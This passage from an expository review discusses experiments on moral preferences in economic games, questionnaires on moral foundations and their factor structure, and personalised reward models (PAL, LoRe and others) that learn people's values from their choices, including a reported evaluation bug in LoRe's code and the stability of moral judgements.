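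These methods require researchers to ask people about each new situation, so a theory that predicted what people consider right would be more useful. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov proposed one in 2020, in which an outcome is less appropriate the further the players' payments fall short of what they could have had. The theory makes testable predictions, but some of them fail. It implies that people never consider it right to make one person poorer and nobody richer. Yet some people tell the truth when a lie would benefit both players, and when Tappin and Capraro's labels favoured equality, 60% chose it, although it cost another player 10 cents and benefited no one. Capraro and Perc suggest that future research could use software to help predict P from the emotional tone of the instructions.

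Cooperation in coordination games is harder for the moral preference hypothesis to explain. Capraro, Rodriguez-Lara and Ruiz-Martos, in *Preferences for efficiency, rather than preferences for morality, drive cooperation*, had 436 people play a two-player stag hunt and then the trade-off game. In the stag hunt, the safe choice always pays 25 cents, while cooperating pays 40 cents if the other player cooperates and 5 cents otherwise. If a wish to do right leads people to cooperate in the stag hunt, those who follow the moral label in the trade-off game should cooperate more.

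People who chose the option favoured by the labels were no more likely to cooperate in the stag hunt than people who chose against the labels. When the labels favoured the efficient option, 61% of those who chose it cooperated, compared with 63% of those who chose equality. When the labels favoured equality, 59% of those who chose it cooperated, compared with 73% of those who chose the efficient option, which the experimenters had called unfair. Capraro and colleagues conclude that people cooperate in the stag hunt mainly because they want a higher total. The data are fairly good evidence against a strong moral motive in this game, but weaker evidence for a concern with efficiency. That evidence comes mostly from the 81 people who chose the efficient option against the label, and there was no such relationship when the label favoured efficiency.

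The researchers suggest an explanation that would limit the moral preference hypothesis without refuting it: people may see less moral merit in an act that could benefit them. Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma always costs the cooperator something, whereas in a stag hunt it pays if the other player does the same. In a second study, only 61% of people considered it right to cooperate in the stag hunt, compared with 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers acknowledge that cost can't be the only factor, since wording affects moral judgements in the trade-off game even though neither option requires a real sacrifice.

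The payoffs support their explanation. A player who cares only about money should cooperate in this stag hunt if the other player is more than 57% likely to cooperate. About 63% of players cooperated, so cooperating earned 27 cents on average and the safe choice earned 25. A selfish player with accurate expectations would therefore have cooperated too. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's traffic-light task did not clearly predict how much people sent as trustors or offered in the ultimatum game, and those choices can also be profitable. Capraro and Perc leave open whether the moral phenotype includes such choices.

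## Whether moral values have several dimensions

In Capraro and Perc's formula, behaviour depends partly on what each person thinks is right, so the structure of people's values matters as well as the structure of their acts. The two structures can differ. Suppose compassion and respect for rules are unrelated across people, and each has the same effect on how much people contribute to a public good as on how much they return as trustees. Apart from random error, the two acts would correlate perfectly, and researchers who studied only the games would find one dimension where there are two values. Acts can also have more dimensions than the values behind them, because people can approve of two acts equally but be willing to pay for only one.

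Judgements can also reveal values that choices hide. A dictator who gives half evidently likes equal shares, but we can't tell from that choice what the person thinks of giving more. For *How Do Basic Personality Traits Map Onto Moral Judgments of Fairness-Related Actions?*, Andrejević, Smillie and colleagues (2021) analysed how good or bad 313 Australian students thought it was for someone else to share each amount from $0 to $10. One number could not describe what the students thought was right, even for this single act in a single game, because they differed in how warmly they judged generous offers, how leniently they judged low ones and how much they favoured equal ones. These three patterns accounted for 93.8% of the variation in their judgements. When students also learned how the recipient had treated somebody else, they differed in how far they thought the new offer should match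 that treatment.

### Five moral foundations

The best-known theory of the dimensions of moral values is moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph introduced in 2004. It originally proposed five basic moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Care and fairness are "individualising" foundations, because they protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment. The other three are "binding" foundations, because they hold groups together. In the original questionnaire, people rate how strongly they agree with moral statements and how relevant certain considerations are to right and wrong, such as whether someone betrayed their group.

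If there are five foundations, a model in which each question reflects only its own foundation should reproduce the correlations between questions. Researchers often test this with the comparative fit index (CFI), which measures how much better the model fits than one in which all the questions are unrelated. A perfect score is 1, and values above 0.90 usually count as acceptable and above 0.95 as good. Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa (2019), in *Mapping morality with a compass*, collected the published results for the five-foundation model. The index was at most 0.88 in the original data, 0.88 in Italy, 0.83 in New Zealand, 0.78 in Turkey, and 0.68 in both Korea and Sweden.

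Curry and colleagues also gave the questionnaire to 1,042 British and 469 American adults. The relevance questions produced two factors in the United States and three in Britain, one of which was a single question about disgust. Care and fairness merged in both countries, as did loyalty and authority. The agreement questions did produce five factors in Britain, but one was about family and another about gender roles.

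Poor fit does not mean that morality has a single dimension. The theory's developers had found that five factors fitted better than two or one. Some of the questions were also poor measures. In the British sample, the three agreement questions on fairness had a reliability of only 0.28. The CFI tends to be low when answers correlate weakly, because weak correlations leave little for any model to explain. Many researchers have responded by using only the two broad groups, individualising and binding, but Curry and colleagues found that a model with the five foundations grouped under these two also fitted badly.

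Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, tried to repair the model instead, using five studies totalling 11,496 people. Their revised model has seven factors. Care and fairness are unchanged, loyalty is split into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country, purity is split into purity and sanctity, and authority is narrowed to a concern with hierarchy. The model also has higher-level individualising and binding factors, and a general factor that may reflect only a tendency to agree with statements.

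### A revised questionnaire in 19 countries

The theory's developers have since replaced the questionnaire. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) split fairness into equality (equal treatment and outcomes) and proportionality (rewards that match merit or contribution). They wrote 116 statements and reduced them to 36, six for each foundation, after collecting data in several countries. The table paraphrases the statements with the highest and lowest loadings on their own foundation among 3,902 people in 19 countries.

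| Foundation | Strongest statement | Weakest statement |
|---|---|---|
| Care | We should care for people in emotional pain (0.74) | Everyone should comfort people in hard times (0.64) |
| Equality | Equal earnings would make the world better (0.88) | Teams should share rewards equally, whoever worked harder (0.38) |
| Proportionality | Hard workers should end up richer (0.72) | I am happy when people get recognition for merit (0.27) |
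| Loyalty | Disloyalty to one's country upsets me (0.83) | A sports team's strength comes from its members' loyalty (0.10) |
| Authority | Children should learn to respect authority (0.59) | A strong leader is good for society (0.32) |
| Purity | Chastity is an important virtue (0.84) | People should treat the body as a temple (0.21) |

The statements about care cluster tightly, but those for some of the other values cluster more loosely. The three statements about loyalty to one's country load at 0.70 to 0.83 on the loyalty factor, while the other three loyalty statements load at 0.37 or less, so the factor measures patriotism better than loyalty in general. The statement closest to norm-enforcing punishment, about enjoying seeing cheats caught and punished, belongs to proportionality but loads on it at only 0.29, and at no more than 0.20 on the other five factors. A person's six scores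 may therefore be a poor guide to how much they enjoy seeing cheats punished.

The six foundations fit less well under a stricter test. When every statement could load on all six factors, the CFI was 0.979. When each statement could load only on its own foundation, the CFI was 0.896, just below the usual standard, although two other measures of fit were satisfactory. The first figure is also somewhat inflated, because Atari and colleagues had already used the same people's answers to discard 14 statements that loaded on more than one factor. A fairer test would choose the statements with one sample and measure the fit in another.

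The evidence for dividing fairness in two is better. Equality and proportionality correlated at only 0.21 on average, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. The two scales had average reliabilities of 0.89 and 0.83, so correcting for random error would raise the average correlation only to about 0.24. Someone who thinks everyone should have the same income is therefore not especially likely either to favour or to oppose rewarding hard work. This matters for dictator games. A dictator who earned the money has a claim to it based on merit, so the two kinds of fairness could lead to very different gifts. If the dictator received the money by luck, there is no such claim, and both kinds could lead to the same gift.

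How the foundations group together varies between countries. Among 262,629 Americans who took the original questionnaire, care and fairness (the individualising foundations) formed one cluster, almost completely separate from loyalty, authority and purity (the binding foundations). Another American sample, which took the new questionnaire, also produced two clusters, with equality joining care and proportionality joining the binding foundations. But in 16 of the 19 countries in the main study, all six foundations formed a single cluster. The exceptions were Ireland and New Zealand, which resembled the United States, and Peru, where equality and purity formed their own cluster. The division into individualising and binding values may therefore describe a few countries better than it describes people in general.

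A tendency to agree with statements would be a simpler explanation for a single cluster than a general moral trait. Agreeing with any of the 36 statements raises the score, so people who agree readily will score higher on every foundation. Some puzzling results in a later, mostly American, sample could have the same cause. Purity correlated with right-wing authoritarianism at 0.73, as we would expect, but also with left-wing authoritarianism at 0.30 and with psychopathy at 0.43. Equality correlated with psychopathy at 0.32. It is hard to see why people who value chastity or equal incomes should be more callous, but people who agree with most statements would score higher on all these scales. Including statements that lower the score when people agree with them would help separate moral concern from a tendency to agree.

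Researchers also disagree about how well the foundations transfer between cultures. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory* reports that data from 30 societies support at least five moralities, although some questions load differently in Western and non-Western cultures. Atari and colleagues object that sorting societies into two groups ignores the large differences within each. They cite another test of the same short questionnaire, in 27 countries, which found that scores could not be validly compared between countries. In their own study, average scores could be compared for every foundation except purity.

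A German study may help settle how many factors the new questionnaire has. Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026) published their plan, *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, before collecting any data. They intend to recruit about 1,200 people, use half of the sample to choose between models, and test the chosen model on the other half. One of the alternatives has seven factors, with loyalty to group and loyalty to country as separate factors, because a recent study found that loyalty had two parts.

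### Seven kinds of cooperation

Curry and colleagues think moral foundations theory has the wrong list of foundations. They argue that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and they use game theory to work out what those problems are. Each type of problem should produce its own moral domain. The table lists the seven domains they identify, with paraphrased statements from their questionnaire.

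| Domain | Problem of cooperation | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Helping genetic relatives | Family interests should always come first |
| Group | Coordinating for mutual benefit | People have a duty to help others in their community |
| Reciprocity | Exchanging benefits without being cheated | People should return favours when they can |
| Heroism | Settling conflicts by displaying strength | Courage is the most admirable trait |
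| Deference | Settling conflicts by giving way | People should defer to their superiors |
| Fairness | Dividing a disputed resource | Everyone deserves the same treatment |
| Property | Respecting whoever had something first | Starving people may steal food (agreement lowers the score) |

Curry and colleagues deliberately leave care and purity out of their theory. They expect no single domain of harm and care because harming someone can be wrong, as in murder, or right, as in punishment that promotes cooperation. Their theory offers one way to understand Karl, who gives strangers nothing but pays to punish cheats. He may care more about reciprocity than about dividing windfalls, and need not be short of compassion in general.

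The first test involved 1,392 British adults. The researchers began with 154 questions and kept 42, half on relevance and half on agreement. Both halves produced the seven predicted factors. The relevance questions produced the same seven in the American sample, which is good evidence because the questions had been fixed beforehand. For the agreement questions, a standard rule for choosing the number of factors supported only five in that sample, with heroism merged into deference and reciprocity merged into group loyalty. The predicted seven did appear when the researchers set the number of factors to seven. Model fit, measured by the comparative fit index (CFI), was acceptable for the relevance questions in both countries but unacceptable for the agreement questions.

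The wording of the questions probably makes the seven domains look more distinct than they are. The three relevance questions on heroism are about whether someone acted heroically, showed courage or was brave, and those on reciprocity include keeping an agreement and keeping a promise. Questions this close in meaning will form a factor in almost any sample, as nearly identical games do. The property factor may also partly reflect how people respond to reversed questions, as Curry and colleagues acknowledge, because property was the only domain in which agreeing with the statements lowered the score.

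The number seven also depends on treating the two kinds of question as measures of the same thing. For fairness and property, scores on the relevance questions were at most weakly correlated with scores on the agreement questions. A model that combined the two kinds of question fitted badly in both countries. The best model had 14 factors, with separate but correlated factors for relevance and agreement in each domain. What people consider relevant to morality evidently differs from what they endorse, and neither kind of question measures how they behave.

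Zakharin and Bates also found seven factors, though theirs include care, purity and sanctity but not heroism, reciprocity or property. The number of factors each study finds depends partly on which statements the researchers wrote. Equality separates from proportionality, and family from property, in large samples and under different methods. This is strong evidence that moral values have more than one dimension, but the evidence for any exact number is much weaker.

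### Two sides of utilitarian thinking

Values can have several dimensions even when philosophers derive them from one principle. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that does the most good overall, counting everyone equally. Psychologists had long measured this outlook mainly with dilemmas, such as whether to push one person in front of a runaway trolley to save five. Kahane, Everett and colleagues argued in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2018) that such dilemmas measure only one of its two dimensions.

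"Beyond Sacrificial Harm: A Two-Dimensional Model of Utilitarian Psychology" distinguishes impartial beneficence from instrumental harm. Impartial beneficence is the view that people should help strangers as readily as those close to them. One statement used to measure it is that people should feel obliged to donate a kidney to someone who needs it. Instrumental harm is the view that harming some people is acceptable if it helps more people. One statement used to measure it is that torturing an innocent person is permissible if it would prevent a bomb from killing hundreds.

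A consistent utilitarian should tend to accept both impartial beneficence and instrumental harm. Among the general public, however, scores on the two were only weakly correlated. People who scored higher on impartial beneficence tended to be more concerned about others' suffering, while those who scored higher on instrumental harm tended to score higher on psychopathy. Whether someone accepts one implication of a principle is therefore a poor guide to whether they accept another. Most people probably reach the two views separately, the first from sympathy and the second from a lack of squeamishness, rather than by reasoning from the principle.

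Giving in the dictator game resembles impartial beneficence, since the recipient is a stranger, but hardly any of the standard games require hurting an innocent person to help several others. A general factor based on those games therefore can't show whether people who give generously would also accept such harm.

### Honesty-humility and the dark factor

Personality research offers a better case for generality. People high in honesty-humility, who are sincere, modest and reluctant to exploit others, gave more in the dictator game in Zhao and colleagues' study. They were also less likely to lie for money in tasks where nobody could catch them, according to Heck and colleagues' 2018 reanalysis of 16 studies with about 5,000 people. One trait predicts both giving and telling the truth, which researchers measure with separate games.

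Honesty-humility does not cover every form of unselfishness. Andrejević and colleagues, summarising earlier work, note that it is related specifically to games that give people a chance to exploit someone. This fits the near-zero correlations between honesty-humility and giving that costs the giver nothing. Hilbig and colleagues reported in 2013 that honesty-humility predicted dictator giving, while a separate trait, forgiving agreeableness, predicted accepting low offers in the ultimatum game. The distinction between not exploiting others and not retaliating against them therefore appears in personality questionnaires as well as in games.

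Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler proposed a broader trait, the "dark factor", in *The Dark Core of Personality* (2018). It is a tendency to pursue one's own benefit while ignoring, accepting or deliberately causing harm to others, together with beliefs that justify doing so. More than 2,500 people answered questionnaires on nine traits, including egoism, narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and spitefulness. A bifactor model with one general factor accounted well for the correlations among them. If the dark factor causes all nine, its opposite might be the general unselfish trait that the theory of strong reciprocity requires.

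Critics doubt that the dark factor is new. Hodson and colleagues found in 2018 that the common core of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism was almost the same as low honesty-humility. Vize and colleagues argued that low agreeableness, broadly defined, explains the core. Defenders reply that the dark factor is strongly related to honesty-humility but not identical to it, partly because it includes spite and the beliefs people use to excuse their behaviour. The dispute is partly about names, since a trait almost the same as low honesty-humility would still be broad.

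The flexibility of the bifactor model is a more serious problem. The researchers also chose the nine scales because they all describe unpleasant people, and several of the scales contain similar statements, so a general factor is hardly surprising. Thomson's model could produce the same correlations without any dark core. The questionnaires do show that people who admit to one kind of selfishness tend to admit to others, which is useful for prediction even if the different kinds have no common cause.

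Even if a dark factor exists, it would not make unselfishness one-dimensional. The factor includes spite, so someone high in it might give little but punish a lot.

### From values to choices in games

If values matter, they should predict what people do. Curry and colleagues asked Americans how often they had performed various cooperative acts in the past year. Their questionnaire predicted ten of these acts better than the original foundations questionnaire did, three equally well and one worse. But participants reported both their values and their acts themselves, so a wish to seem good could have raised both sets of answers.

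*Moral preferences in ultimatum and impunity games* (Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara, 2025) reports two experiments in which 2,572 people made real choices. In the first, 819 people played an ultimatum game and 723 played an impunity game, where only the responder loses money if they refuse an offer. In this version, the proposer never learned of a refusal, so making an offer was effectively giving money in a dictator game. Everyone made an offer out of 10 cents, named the smallest offer they would accept, and later answered the original foundations questionnaire.

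People with higher overall scores offered more in the impunity game but not in the ultimatum game, probably because they feared rejection in the ultimatum game, where 84% of people offered half. Responders with higher scores also demanded more in both games. But the reported results imply that overall scores had correlations of only about 0.14 with impunity offers and 0.08 with demands. Even if each decision had a reliability of 0.5, correcting for that would raise the 0.14 only to 0.20.

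The overall score also hides opposite relationships. The table shows how many cents each decision changed for each additional point on the questionnaire's 0-to-5 scale, holding the other group of values constant.

| Decision | Care and fairness | Loyalty, authority and purity |
|---|---|---|
| Offer, impunity game | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Offer, ultimatum game | 0.09 | −0.03 |
| Smallest acceptable offer, impunity game | −0.22 | 0.30 |
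| Smallest acceptable offer, ultimatum game | 0.06 | 0.13 |

People who placed more weight on care and fairness gave more and demanded less in the impunity game. Those who placed more weight on binding values demanded more in both games. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara suggest that the first group may see no point in refusing an offer when the refusal doesn't affect the proposer. The pattern resembles the division between giving and punishing, with different values behind each, and a single morality score would miss most of it. However, the researchers had not planned this comparison, and the relationship between binding values and impunity offers is borderline.

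The questionnaire is also a crude measure for this purpose, because it covers chastity and patriotism but not what a responder should accept. Bašić and Verrina measured personal norms more directly by having participants rate the very acts they would later choose between. People also answered the questionnaire after playing, so someone who had just given half might have described fairness as more important in order to be consistent.

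The second experiment changed people's motivation instead of measuring their values. Half of the 1,030 participants read an instruction to decide based on what they thought was morally right. In the impunity game, this raised average offers from 4.3 to 4.9 pence out of 10 and average demands from 3.4 to 4.2 pence. In the ultimatum game, it had no clear effect on either. We might expect both offers and demands to rise in the impunity game if a single wish to do right works through different norms, but we can't tell from averages whether the same people changed both.

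The ultimatum results are harder to reconcile with a moral motive for punishment. Most proposers already offered half, so their offers had little room to rise. Responders demanded only 4.0 pence on average and could easily have demanded more, but the instruction to think about what was right did not make them more willing to punish low offers. Perhaps those who reject unfair offers already feel justified, or perhaps the instruction made some people stricter and others more forgiving. Asking each responder beforehand whether rejecting a low offer is right would distinguish these explanations, because under the second, the instruction should raise demands only among those who say yes.

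## Learning a person's values from choices

To fit a reward model, developers usually show people two answers to the same request and record which one they choose. The model gives every answer a score, r. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of choosing A over B = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

If the scores are equal, the probability of choosing A is 50%. If A scores 1 higher, it is 73%, and if A scores 2 higher, it is 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities.

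Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, in which each choice adds a penalty of log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))). The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. Training adjusts the model to minimize the total penalty. If someone picks A over B three times out of four, the best-fitting score for A is about 1.1 higher than for B, which gives a 75% probability of choosing A. Because a neural network computes the scores from the text, the model can also score answers that nobody has rated.

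### Weights on a line or across a plane

The same formula applies to economic games if the score is a person's utility, written as a weighted sum of an option's features. Take three features: the chooser's own money, a stranger's money and the money taken from a cheat. If own money has a weight of 1,

u = own money + a × stranger's money + b × money taken from the cheat.

Suppose Ruth, who gives but never punishes, has a = 1.2 and b = 0, while Karl, who punishes but never gives, has a = 0 and b = 0.4. Each can split $10 equally with a stranger or keep it all, and each can spend $5 to take $15 from a cheat. Splitting changes utility by −5 + 5a, and punishing changes it by −5 + 15b. Ruth therefore has a 73% chance of splitting and less than a 1% chance of punishing. For Karl, the two probabilities are reversed.

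If one trait produces all unselfish behaviour, everyone's weights lie along one line:

(a, b) = (a₀, b₀) + t(c, d).

People differ only in t, their position on the line, so a learner that finds t from one kind of choice can predict all the others. Suppose a learner believes the line is b = a/3. After watching Ruth split her money, it infers that her b is 0.4 and gives her a 73% chance of punishing the cheat. After watching Karl keep everything, it infers that his b is 0 and gives him a chance below 1%. It is wrong about both, even though it was nearly certain about Karl.

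If giving and punishing are separate dispositions, people's weights are spread across the plane, and the learner has to estimate a and b separately. If people follow personal norms, two weights are not enough, because choices also depend on how right each act seems. The payments don't include this feature, and a change of wording can alter it.

### What one choice predicts about another

The correlations from the games show how well a learner could predict a person's choices in practice. In the 2014 American data, cooperative decisions correlated with one another at 0.41 on average, so one decision predicts 17% of the variance in another. Using that one decision reduces the typical prediction error by only 9%, compared with guessing the average for everyone. Three cooperative decisions together would predict about 28% of the variance in a fourth. With an unlimited number, the figure would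 approach 41%.

Cooperation hardly correlated with punishment, so in these data a person's choices in dictator games predict essentially nothing about their punishment decisions. Even if the underlying dispositions correlated at 0.2, a perfect measure of someone's cooperativeness would predict less than 1% of the variance in a single punishment decision. Punishment decisions correlated with each other at 0.23, so one of them would predict about 5% of the variance in another, which is more than any number of dictator games would predict.

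The choice formula shows why more dictator games don't help. A choice between two options gives information only about the features on which they differ. Splitting $10 and keeping it have the same effect on cheats, so b drops out of the comparison. The features also need to vary separately. Suppose a learner only ever offered people a package that costs them $10, gives a stranger $5 and takes $15 from a cheat. The package would change both Ruth's and Karl's utility by −10 + 6, so the learner couldn't tell them apart.

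A learner therefore needs questions that test giving and punishing separately, with more than one game for each. It needs separate questions about honesty for the same reason. If norms matter, it also needs to describe some choices in different words and ask people which option they think is right.

Assuming one dimension when there are two can make a learner's predictions worse than simply predicting the average. Suppose giving and punishing are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Predicting average punishment for everyone produces a mean squared error of 1, while predicting that people punish exactly as much as they give produces an error of 2. In general, the second error is 2(1 − r), where r is the correlation between giving and punishing, so the assumption helps only if r is above 0.5.

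Even a little data on punishment would expose the mistake, but a learner that chooses its own questions may never collect any. In the 2014 data, cooperative decisions had higher loadings than punishment decisions. A learner that assumed a single trait would therefore rate questions about giving as more informative and keep asking them. Its predictions about giving would be accurate enough to hide the mistake.

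In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated active learning, which selects each question for how informative it is expected to be. Active learning needed fewer questions than random selection, provided the simulated people's preferences roughly fit the assumed model. It had little or no advantage when the model was badly wrong, for example because it left out features that people used. Sudden, large changes in preferences similarly reduced the advantage when there were many features.

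### Reward models with a few weights per person

Most reward models give one set of scores for everybody. Personalised reward models give each user their own weights on a small set of shared dimensions. Designers fit these dimensions to many people's choices, so a new user needs to make only enough choices to estimate a few weights.

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) assumes that every user has an ideal answer, represented by a point in space, and prefers whichever answer is closer to it. Each person's ideal point is a mixture of K prototypes, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. One prototype was too few when the researchers built differences in taste into the data. In one test, they added colour filters to pairs of images and simulated two groups of users who liked different colours. A model with a single shared taste predicted 75.4% of choices correctly, while PAL predicted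 95.2%.

On real choices, however, adding prototypes made little difference. When predicting human choices between summaries of Reddit posts, PAL was right 59.3% of the time with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how such datasets are made. Companies and researchers often give raters strict rules for judging answers and keep only raters who agree with them, which removes the differences that a personalised model needs. In one large set of image comparisons, different users disagreed about only 701 of 12,487 pairs.

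LoRe replaces the prototypes with several basic scoring functions. A user's score for an answer is a weighted average of the basic scores. Bose and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the number of functions, between 2 and 50. They tested LoRe on PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers by 1,500 people from 75 countries. They reported that LoRe predicted 71.0% of choices, compared with 62.5% for a model that used the same scores for everyone.

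Those figures are unreliable. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found that LoRe's published code added brackets and quotation marks to the rejected answers but not to the chosen ones. A model could therefore identify the rejected answer from its punctuation. When Eldagla and colleagues corrected this, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the general-purpose reward model they had started from. They report that LoRe's developers confirmed the error had affected the published results.

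Eldagla and colleagues then built their own model, in which each person's weights are the population's shared weights plus a personal deviation. Setting all the deviations to zero shows how much they contribute. The table shows the share of new choices their models predicted correctly.

| Data | Same weights for everyone | Personal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users with planted tastes | 52% | 91% |
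| PRISM answers with planted tastes | 57% | 88% |
| Real choices from the Community Alignment dataset | 67% | 67% |

The method can evidently find large personal differences, but it found nothing useful in the real choices, even for people who had made more than 200 of them. For people who weren't in the training data, learning personal weights from five choices made predictions slightly worse. Results on the unaltered PRISM data were also close to zero. Eldagla and colleagues note that differences could still exist that are weaker or that their representation of the answers doesn't capture. Even with planted tastes, the method matched only about half of the simulated users to their own preferences.

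The number of dimensions in these models mostly reflects design choices, so comparing it with the number of factors in the games is not very informative. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) lists default settings of two prototypes for PAL, eight basic functions for LoRe and 16 for a similar method called PReF. PAL's default assumes one dimension of taste, because two prototypes whose weights add up to 1 put every user somewhere between two extremes, and LoRe's eight functions allow seven dimensions for the same reason.

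Accuracy is also a poor guide to the number of dimensions. Eldagla and colleagues built each simulated user's tastes from ten concepts, but a single dimension predicted 89% of choices when weights could be negative. Negative weights let one user like what another disliked. LoRe does not allow them, and it did no better than chance with one function but also reached 89% with two. Adding dimensions beyond four brought no improvement.

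Other recent methods are designed to learn more from a few choices per user. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) learns starting weights from which the model can adapt quickly to a new person. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) estimates a range of plausible weights for each user instead of a single set. Both could reduce errors caused by scarce data, but neither can recover differences that don't appear in people's recorded choices.

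### Taste in answers is not moral disposition

None of this shows how many moral dispositions people have. Someone who compares two chatbot answers is mostly judging how well they are written. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, used a language model to list reasons for choosing one option over another and condense them into named dimensions. These included moral integrity, social harmony, tradition and privacy for moral dilemmas, acidity and sweetness for wines, and conciseness, structure, clarity and depth for chatbot answers. Preferring short answers has no obvious connection with giving money to strangers. The researchers fixed the number of dimensions in advance, at ten or fifteen, so their results do not show how many there are.

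Raters also give up nothing by choosing an answer, even when they prefer a chatbot's appeal for generosity to a more selfish reply, whereas someone who shares in a dictator game gives up part of what they could have kept.

The answers people choose between may also be too similar to reveal their moral differences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, compared the values of 15,000 people in five countries with the answers of 21 language models. People differed widely, even within the United States, but the answers of all 21 models leaned towards secular values and self-expression. If both answers in a choice express the same values, those values cancel out of the choice formula, just as b does in a dictator game. A reward model fitted to such choices could assign everyone the same preferences even if their morals differ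 greatly.

Choices about moral dilemmas are more relevant, and individual weights do seem to help predict them. Wojtowicz and colleagues asked 450 people, 20 times each, which of two actions was more ethical or understandable. Fitting each person's weights on the ten named dimensions predicted choices 8.1 percentage points better than fitting weights on ten random ones. This comparison shows that the named dimensions are useful, but it doesn't test whether one dimension would have done as well as ten.

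### Whether people answer the same way twice

A learner can find a stable weight only if people's choices are reasonably stable. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, how long they had waited and how many people depended on them. In the larger of two studies, 52 people answered at least 300 questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers repeated six of the comparisons several times, varying the order of the patients and features.

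People gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on comparisons where nearly everyone agreed, but only 86% to 88% of the time on comparisons where people disagreed with one another. A model that predicted each person's usual answer would still be wrong about one time in eight on the disputed comparisons. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed an answer.

Carelessness is probably not the main reason people changed their answers. They took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, with a median of 8 seconds instead of 6. They also changed their answers more often when the two patients had similar scores in a model fitted to all their choices. The choice formula implies this, since a small difference in scores makes the probability of choosing either patient close to 50%.

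Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Simple models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 83% of pairs. Fitting error explains much of the disagreement, because even models of simulated people who always followed a fixed rule agreed on only 89%. Models of different people agreed on 78%, only five percentage points less than models of the same person. The real gap is probably larger, because the models of different people used data from all of each person's sessions and were less noisy.

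A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found similar instability among 404 people who had completed at least three sessions of kidney decisions. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. When the researchers trained a neural network on each person's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group than for the most consistent one. For the least consistent people, errors also tended to increase with time since training. More than 1,400 people had started the study, and those who stayed and passed the attention checks may be steadier than the rest.

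Moral choices are therefore stable enough to show what a person thinks about clear cases, and probably the rough size of their weights, because random changes average out over many questions. They are a poor basis for settling close cases. Some changes also aren't random. Keswani and colleagues found that many of the more consistent people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and looked only at what mattered most, or they may have worked out what they believed. A system should ignore the change if they were tired and follow it if they had worked out their beliefs, but the choices look the same in both cases.

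### Predicting groups instead of people

A language model might predict unselfish choices without any data on the person, because it has read so much about human behaviour. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, gave GPT-4 the instructions from 108 dictator game experiments in 12 countries. They asked it to estimate how 1,000 people would choose. In the standard games, it predicted that people would give 42.4% on average, although they had given 30.6%. It correctly expected peaks at giving nothing, half and everything, but got their sizes wrong:

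| Amount given | Predicted share of people | Actual share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.3% | 34.7% |
| Half | 15.7% | 25.9% |
| Everything | 21.6% | 8.5% |

GPT-4 also partly predicted the effect of wording. In a version where people could only keep or give everything, the share who acted unselfishly ranged from 5% when the instructions described the generous option as "boosting" the other person to 29% when they described the selfish option as "stealing". GPT-4 correctly predicted that "steal" would produce the most unselfishness, but it overestimated both shares, predicting 37% for "boost" and 55% for "steal".

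GPT-4 is several generations old, so these errors are a poor guide to what models can do at the end of 2026. But even a perfect forecast of this kind would describe a population, so we could know that 35% of people keep everything without knowing whether Karl will.

### From what people do to what they value

A system that could predict all of Ruth's choices still might not identify what she values. In Capraro and Perc's formula, u = v + μP, the utility of a choice (u) is what her own payment is worth to her (v) plus how right the act seems (P) multiplied by how much she cares about doing right (μ).

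Choices reveal at most the product of μ and P. If a dictator is indifferent between keeping $10 and splitting it evenly, doing right must be worth exactly $5 to them. The dictator may have a μ of 2.5 and rate splitting as very right (1) and keeping as very wrong (−1), or have a μ of 5 and see half as much difference between the two acts. We could tell these cases apart by asking the dictator to rate both acts, as Bašić and Verrina asked their participants to do, but not by changing the sum of money.

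The kidney questions avoid part of the problem. The chooser gains nothing from either answer, so v cancels out and the choice depends only on what seems right. But someone who cares little about the question and someone who finds it a close call would both answer inconsistently, so the answers still don't separate μ from P.

There is a good case for learning P alone. In Capraro and Rand's trade-off game, 77% of people thought the equal option was right when the wording favoured it, but fewer than half chose it when it cost them 2 cents. A system trained on those choices would infer that most people favour the unequal option. If its job is to divide money among other people, the chooser's 2 cents should not affect the division. Choices can also mislead in the other direction. Capraro and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment in which some dictators paid $1 to avoid playing the game. If they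 had been made to play, some might have shared out of discomfort, and a learner would have wrongly inferred that they wished to give.

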